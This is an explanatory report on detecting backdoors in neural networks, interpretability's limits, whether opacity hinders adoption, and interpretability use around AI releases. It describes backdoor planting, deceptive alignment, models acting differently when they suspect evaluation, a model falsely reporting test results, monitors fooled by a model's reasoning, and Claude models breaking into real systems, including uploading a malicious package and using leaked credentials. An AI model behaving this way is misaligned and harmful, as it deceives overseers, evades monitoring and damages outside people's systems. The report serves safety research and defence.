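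Nobody knows what share of real backdoors a scanner would miss, but researchers have found some likely gaps. One is backdoors that work only some of the time, which need fewer doctored training examples and may be enough for an attacker if a model has many users. Reese and colleagues tested TrojAI's detectors on such backdoors. For models that answer questions about a text, the detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. The results for large language models were worse. By July 2024, four teams had detectors with perfect scores on the original test models, but on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the scores varied widely and the lowest was close to random guessing.

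A backdoor may also lack the signs that a scanner looks for. The Microsoft scanner treats a candidate trigger as more suspicious if it receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. But in two Gemma-2 models with backdoors, Reese and colleagues found that the trigger words "thick" and "seriously" received more attention than in a clean model. This suggests that low attention may not be a reliable sign of every backdoor. It doesn't refute the Microsoft study, because the two studies measured attention differently and Reese and colleagues used only five prompts for each trigger.

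The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 21% would still have about a 5% chance (0.79¹³) of doing the same. So, at 95% confidence, the test can't rule out rates up to about 21%. At that rate, the scanner would flag about 2,080 clean models in the collection along with the 88 real backdoors, and only about one alarm in 25 would be genuine. Even a 1% rate would produce 99 false alarms, more than the number of backdoors found. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

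### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Some apparent false alarms may be real weaknesses, because a network trained on ordinary data can learn a shortcut that works like a trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. If schools in the training photographs often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, the network may label any site with a pitch as a school. An army that knew this could hide a base by building a pitch on it.

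They looked for such weaknesses in TrojAI's clean networks in three ways. First, they counted the clean networks that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. Over the first 12 rounds there were 126 out of 1,730, or about 7%, and in most rounds the share was between 4% and 14%. The flagged networks had often undergone more adversarial training than the others. In one round of text classifiers, half of the 36 flagged networks were trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used in that round. But the detectors may just have been less accurate on unusual data, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone could exploit these networks.

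Reese and colleagues tested this more directly by designing patches to make each of a set of traffic-sign classifiers give the same wrong answer on many pictures. Large patches often worked on clean networks, since a patch that covers most of a sign can act as a sign itself. Small patches on the sign, which resembled TrojAI's planted triggers, were less reliable. Apart from those that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked on more than 80% of pictures, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. For these networks, at least, a scanner could separate most planted triggers from natural weaknesses by how reliably they work.

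A scanner can avoid false alarms by ignoring less reliable patches, which helps an investigator who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the network. But it will then pass networks that a sticker could still fool fairly often, and the network's owner may care more about that risk than about tampering.

Finally, they looked for shortcuts that no small patch could reveal. They trained a network on a collection of more than a million satellite images in about 60 categories, then tested whether its error rate in each category depended on irrelevant circumstances such as the time of day, the month, cloud cover or the part of the world. They measured the difference by

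z = (e₁ − e₂) ÷ √(e(1 − e)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in two groups of images, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and e is the error rate in both groups together. If the network is wrong on 20% of 200 morning images and 35% of 800 others, z is about −4.1, which would very rarely happen by chance.

For military facilities, the network's error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from its error rate at other times, with a z of −14.3. Reese and colleagues tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, but a score that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't show how big the difference was, because z also grows with the number of images. With ten times as many images, the error rates of 20% and 35% would give a z of about −12.9.

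There is no comparable estimate for large language models. TrojAI's researchers compared a clean language model with tampered ones, but they didn't examine naturally occurring weaknesses.

### Misbehaviour without a planted trigger

A model can also misbehave in ways that don't depend on a particular pattern in the input. For example, Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because of badly translated training data. No fixed phrase set off the behaviour, so a search for one would probably have missed the cause. This fault was more a nuisance than a danger, but careless training data could cause more harmful ones in the same way.

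The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control, has considered a more serious possibility called deceptive alignment, in which a model would work out what its training rewards and behave well until it saw signs that training was over. Its paper *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares those signs to a trigger and ordinary training to the attacker. The comparison suggests that research on backdoors could help, but current scanners would face an extra difficulty. The Microsoft scanner starts by recovering memorised examples of the backdoor from the model, and a model that became deceptive through ordinary training might never have seen any.

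### When detection is impossible

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing it, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

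One of their theorems concerns a bank that can run the classifier but can't see inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers generally assume, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered version gives a different output from the original. (Efficient means that the running time doesn't grow too fast with the size of the problem.) More testing therefore wouldn't help the bank, though looking inside the classifier might.

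In their other main result, the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company must use an agreed training method on agreed data, and controls only the method's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for two kinds of simple network, no efficient algorithm can tell whether there is a backdoor, if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they appear.

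This second theorem limits interpretability as much as scanning. If an efficient method could explain one of these networks well enough to predict how it would respond to every small change in an application, the explanation would reveal the backdoor. The theorem rules that out, so no efficient method can make all such networks fully transparent. But the theorem doesn't cover transformers, and it isn't evidence that ordinary attackers hide their backdoors this well.

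Researchers create most of the backdoors they use in tests by doctoring training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. Their backdoor works only if the training process learns from those examples a rule for which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

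Kaneko tested this on four language models. One secret rule depended on whether the number at a single position in a list of 16 was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the secret rule combined all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing. The two sides were also about equally accurate at recognising the trigger in a published attack that uses a style of writing, with 79% for the attacker's models and 80% for the defender's.

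This result covers reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, which a person scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't have. Kaneko also tried collecting examples with the text scanner PICCOLO. This worked for rules that required up to eight phrases to appear together, though the defender generally needed more examples for more complicated rules. With ten phrases, most runs failed. The defender in this test already knew what response the backdoor produced.

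Even when nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to notice when one activates. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game. An attacker picks an original classifier, which answers yes or no. The attacker then receives a randomly chosen trigger and builds an altered classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original with an ordinary input or the altered version with the trigger, and must say which.

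The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two classifiers that disagree on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which was which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to d × ε, up to the 50% of guessing. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and d is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that those classifiers can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. If d is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a trillion, d × ε is one in a million and the defender will almost always win. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, d × ε is 1 and the theorem does not guarantee anything better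 than guessing. Backdoors that affect fewer inputs are therefore easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find by testing.

The defender can win by training several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, though this could take far too long. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about the current input, the defender treats that input as a trigger. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of classifiers that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But they also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

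The Alignment Research Center doubts that the voting method would catch a deceptively aligned model. Such a model would reason carefully about when to misbehave, so the trigger wouldn't be random, and new models might become deceptive for the same reasons. The center is more hopeful about using information on how the model was trained, which a scan of the finished model leaves out.

### Whether a fuller understanding would do better

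In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei set the company a goal for 2027: "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In the longer term, he wants a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He thinks asking a model about its faults would be a poor substitute, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists.

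This broader scan would cover much more than a trigger scan, but it would still miss some problems. If 10% of models had a serious problem and the scan caught nine out of ten of those without false alarms, 1.1% of the models that passed would have one. Researchers would also have to measure how often the scan succeeded, probably by using planted faults that are easier to find than real ones. The tools were also far from complete in 2025. Amodei reported that researchers had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, they had found at most 3% of the concepts.

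Knowing more features wouldn't necessarily expose a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an attempt to find one with sparse autoencoders under very favourable conditions. The researchers knew that the trigger was the word "playfully" and had a clean model for comparison. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of a model's 12 layers, and many of the features seemed meaningful, such as one for quantities and one for music. They then measured how far the active features for text with the trigger overlapped with those for text without it:

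overlap = features active in both ÷ features active in either

If the backdoor had its own feature, the trigger should have reduced the overlap in the tampered model more than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but harmless text did too, so the researchers couldn't conclude they had found the backdoor. They looked at only one tampered model and don't rule out success with better training. Even so, a trigger scan that recovered "playfully" would have been more useful.

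In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that interpretability can provide the high reliability that some people hope for, a hope Nanda admits to having once shared. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that year, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to release very powerful ones. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of even one neuron's role. If so, somebody who had studied a network for years and found nothing wrong would be in much the same position as somebody whose trigger scan had found nothing.

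Nanda's team has changed its work accordingly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on practical tasks. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that simple probes "actually work" and that developers need a portfolio of methods. Trigger scans fit this approach well because researchers can plant backdoors and measure how many the scans catch.

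A portfolio helps most when its methods miss different things. In the collection of 10,000 models, suppose a second scanner also misses 12.2% of backdoors of the kinds it can detect, and its mistakes are independent of the first scanner's. If both scanners can detect every kind of backdoor, the chance that a model passes and still has one falls from 0.12% with one scan to about 0.015% with two. If the same half of all backdoors is undetectable by both, the second scan lowers the risk only from 0.56% to 0.51%. There is some evidence that variety helps, since in one TrojAI round on image classifiers, combining detectors from three teams gave more accurate predictions than combining detectors from any one team. Bullwinkel and colleagues also intend their scanner to be used alongside other defences.

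In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao points to progress in finding simpler circuits that describe networks faithfully, and argues that understanding mechanisms can make it much easier to work out what is going on. Cammarata, quoted by Mowshowitz, goes further and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. Each explained part limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, whereas a vague idea like "deception" may not correspond to any one part. Mowshowitz thinks Cammarata's findings are important but don't show that interpretability will soon be solved. But if Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture is right and some networks have no short and accurate description, people will never have more than partial knowledge of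 them.

If Gao is right, understanding would be especially useful after a scan has found something. A scanner may find a phrase that makes a model write insecure code, but it may not show whether somebody planted that trigger or the model learned it from ordinary data, or what else would have the same effect. If the real trigger is a style of writing, blocking the phrase is no defence, because the attacker can write another sentence in that style. The owner could try to remove the backdoor by retraining the model, but Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet be certain that retraining has removed all of it.

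## Whether opacity keeps neural networks out of use

Organisations use large models even though nobody can yet show, either by scanning for triggers or by studying a model's features, that such a model is free of hidden faults. This casts doubt on the claim, common since about 2016, that opacity is one of the main obstacles to deploying neural networks.

### Explanations that stayed with the engineers

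*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't use explanation tools. They hoped such tools would help them learn why a model did badly on certain inputs, notice when incoming data had changed, get models through audits and answer customers' complaints.

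The other 30 or so talked mainly about explanations their organisations already used. These usually scored how much each input had contributed to one prediction, and they were usually meant for the engineers who had built the model. Of eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list in detail, five served engineers. The others served loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions. Nobody reported deploying a method that explained a model as a whole.

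Explanations stayed inside the organisation for several reasons. The explanations often conflicted with subject experts' judgement, partly because the models had picked up correlations with no causal basis. Some kinds took too long to produce while a customer waited, and some could leak private training data. Many organisations also lacked a clear idea of why they wanted explanations. One research scientist described managers promoting explainability strongly, and it sometimes became a formality.

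These organisations had put models into use before they could explain them to the people affected. The interviews can't show how many others had decided against using models because of their opacity, since an organisation that had made that decision would have had little to say about explaining a model. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may have cared more about explanations than other organisations do.

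### What organisations say holds them back

More recent surveys reach many more organisations but ask broader questions. The consulting firm McKinsey ran three of them. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, *Building the AI-powered organization* covers business leaders in general, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers employees at all levels. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a fourth survey, of the financial sector worldwide.

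| Survey | Who answered | Question | Leading answers | Place of explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, on trust | About 500 organisations, December 2025 to January 2026 | Barriers to using AI agents at full scale | Security and risk (nearly two-thirds), well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limits | Not among the leading barriers named |
| McKinsey, on organisations | More than 10,000 leaders in 15 countries | Barriers to AI | Regulatory, ethical and legal risk; concerns about AI itself; organisational problems | Not among the leading barriers named |
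| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people, May to June 2026 | Whether running costs had limited AI use | Yes, for about 20% | Outside the question |
| Burges Salmon | Financial firms, regulators and vendors | Obstacles to adoption, and main risks | Obstacles: poor data, old computer systems, too few skilled staff | Among the top-ranked risks |

Explainability appears by name only in the financial survey, which lists it as a risk rather than an obstacle. A bank can consider something a serious risk and still go ahead. In the survey on trust, 74% of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity, but for almost every kind of risk, fewer organisations were addressing it than considered it relevant.

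The broad categories may also hide worries about opacity. A manager who fears that an AI agent will act unpredictably could choose "security and risk". A lender that can't give an applicant reasons for a refusal could choose "regulation". The surveys therefore don't support the claim that opacity is a leading obstacle, but they are too coarse to refute it.

Many British financial firms admit to using AI systems they don't fully understand. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 118 firms took part and that nearly half of the users had only a "partial understanding" of their AI. One reason was that outside suppliers provided a third of the systems, up from 17% in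 2022. Some of these firms may not know what their supplier built, in which case better documentation would help them more than a sparse autoencoder.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a different survey, from early 2025, in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the economy. The 21% and 75% figures differ largely because the surveys covered different firms, and large firms adopt AI much more often than small ones. Finance is heavily regulated, so its above-average figure suggests that strict rules don't keep AI out. But financial firms also have plenty of data and money, and they might have adopted even more AI if it had been easier to explain.

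Surveys of adoption are poorly suited to showing whether opacity keeps neural networks out of use. Suppose 100 lenders consider using a neural network to approve loans. Sixty adopt one, 25 choose a simple scoring formula because they have to give applicants reasons, and 15 drop the idea because their data are poor. A survey of the 60 adopters would miss the lenders whom opacity had stopped. A survey of all 100 that asked whether they used AI might count the scoring formulas and report 85% adoption. Opacity would have changed the decisions of 25 lenders, but a survey would reveal this only if it asked what they had considered and rejected.

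### Explaining a decision and understanding a network

Regulation could make opacity an obstacle even for firms that don't mind it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess borrowers, job applicants and students. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering their accuracy and the known circumstances in which they could cause harm. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

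A bank that uses a neural network to assess mortgages could meet much of Articles 13 and 14 with test results, documentation and trained staff. Test results wouldn't satisfy Article 86, because an applicant who knows that the network is right about 95% of applicants still doesn't know why the bank refused them. The bank would have to give an explanation such as "the network rated you a high risk, mainly because the loan is large compared with your income". This requires much less than full transparency, since nobody has to know how the network would treat every other applicant.

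The explanation must still be correct, but Article 86 sets no technical test of correctness. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that widely used attribution methods can't be used to determine reliably whether a higher income would help an applicant. A bank acting in good faith could therefore give every refused applicant a clear explanation that misdescribed the network.

Most of these requirements do not yet apply. The rules for stand-alone systems were due in August 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements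 begin. The requirements for high-risk systems therefore can't have forced anyone to withdraw a network yet, although some firms may have held back in anticipation. Once they apply, researchers could compare adoption before and after, but the effect of the transparency requirement would be mixed up with those of the other duties that begin on the same day.

Older rules already affect how banks use models. Bhatt and colleagues cite the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. They also describe financial firms' internal audits to comply with SR 11-7, American guidance on model risk. An audit should check that a model is conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what later happened. The check for soundness comes closest to a duty to understand the model, but firms wanted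 to do it partly by changing an input slightly and seeing whether the output changed too much. If an extra £1 of income raised an applicant's estimated risk of default from 5% to 30%, for example, the auditors would have good reason to reject the model, even if they couldn't explain the jump.

British regulators have also treated explainability as something for banks to manage. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes meetings that the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, held with firms in late 2025 to identify barriers to adoption. The firms broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. In similar meetings, chief risk officers discussed explainability alongside data quality, monitoring and how much risk to accept.

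Medical regulators can rely more directly on testing. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images. The FDA's announcement cited a study of 900 patients in which the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. A trial like this can show that software works on a certain kind of patient without showing how it works. It can't guarantee the same performance elsewhere, as Chapagai and colleagues found when they tested X-ray networks at new hospitals.

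Aviation guidance combines the two approaches. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers of machine learning that assists or works with people to document and test the data, the training and the finished model. It also asked for explanations suited to different users, such as pilots in flight and engineers investigating a fault. But EASA accepted that developers may not always be able to explain a system's workings well enough, and asked them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. A conventional backup system, for example, could take over if the network's output looked wrong. Opacity can therefore make an aircraft system more expensive and limit what it does without ruling it out.

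None of these rules requires full transparency. They show that opacity has led to extra audits, explanations and backup systems in some regulated uses, but not how many useful products it has delayed.

### Widespread use without understanding

Opacity hasn't prevented the widespread use of neural networks. General-purpose language models have more than a billion weekly users, although nobody can explain most of what happens inside them. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, and 44% said they were expanding it across the organisation, up from 38% a year earlier. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes AI as quickly becoming a central part of the financial system.

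Neural networks could be popular even if opacity limits their use, because many common uses let people check the result. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email can read the shorter version before sending it, but a patient can't check a diagnosis that way. People may be avoiding AI in exactly the cases where they can't check the result, and a count of users would not show this.

In June 2026 the researchers Horvitz and West warned that people's understanding of AI was falling behind its capabilities. Their concern is close to the opposite of the older claim that opacity keeps neural networks out of use. If opacity reliably did so, the growing gap would mostly delay useful products. The gap is more dangerous if companies release poorly understood systems anyway.

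### Looking inside before a release

At least one leading developer now uses interpretability tools on its models before releasing them. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a section on white-box analysis, which examines a model's internal workings. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, explains that the company used a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that had influenced the model's behaviour. These included features labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

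In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Behavioural tests can reveal such actions, but interpretability analyses also suggested that the model was aware, while acting, that it was doing something it shouldn't. That affects how to correct the behaviour, because a model that hasn't learned a rule needs different training from one that has learned it and breaks it anyway.

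Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes the process in more detail. An AI investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. It could also read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, and it looked for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from its written output. Another AI grouped the findings into ten patterns, and people reviewed them. In one pattern, the model thought it was being evaluated but behaved well without mentioning it. In another, it seemed to have decided on a harmful action before deliberating in writing about whether to take it.

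Descriptions of a model's activations could add to what a transcript shows. In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and told the user that the second version "wins decisively" in its test runs. It couldn't run code in that conversation, so the transcript alone was enough to show that the statement was false. The descriptions described the statement as an invention, which suggests that the model wasn't merely confused about what it had done. In a simulated conversation with a lonely and dependent user, the model gave good advice throughout, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to the conversation as a graded exercise. Nothing in the visible text mentioned grading. The good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real person.

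Anthropic judged that none of the ten patterns indicated a significant concern about the model's aims, so the analysis gave it no reason to withhold the model. But the investigator examined only transcripts in which the model's visible behaviour looked suspicious, and the activations came from an early version of the model. The method could help interpret a problem that behavioural tests had found, but it was unlikely to discover one they had missed. The main behavioural audit was much broader, with about 4,100 automated investigations.

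### Looking inside after the break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database.

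In July the company had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and the company thought they believed it. In September it withdrew this diagnosis and admitted it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

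Behavioural experiments provided most of the evidence for the change. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as probably coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

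The researchers also restarted the model from just before it committed to the upload, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. It abandoned the original route for the upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

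In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Similar edits revealed a different cause for this incident. The table shows how often the model acted against the company's website in reruns.

| Information added to the transcript | Share of runs in which the model acted against the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
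| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof did not change its behaviour, which depended on whether it inferred that it had permission. The researchers could establish this without examining the model's activations.

The internal evidence was more tentative. Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the natural language autoencoder's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text didn't. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool does this when a model really is in a simulation. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede particular words, found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated,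 compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told them that its actions were harmless. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the phrase may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and would probably have carried on afterwards. A comparison from another model is somewhat more persuasive. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where that model said it wouldn't attack a real target but continued anyway, and the researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped.

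Anthropic calls the internal results for Mythos 5 inconclusive by themselves, and puts more trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The internal results were still useful as a check that didn't depend on the model's honesty. A test of one of the company's automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript shows why such a check is needed. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. In this case, removing the reasoning worked well enough without anyone having to interpret the model's internals.

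Neither kind of evidence had predicted the incidents. The June system card had mentioned reckless actions, but Anthropic says its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic has since added one to its standard tests. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of simulated runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Whenever Mythos 5.1 did so, it had first written, correctly, that the environment was fake. The test therefore can't show how it would behave if it mistook the real internet for a simulation.
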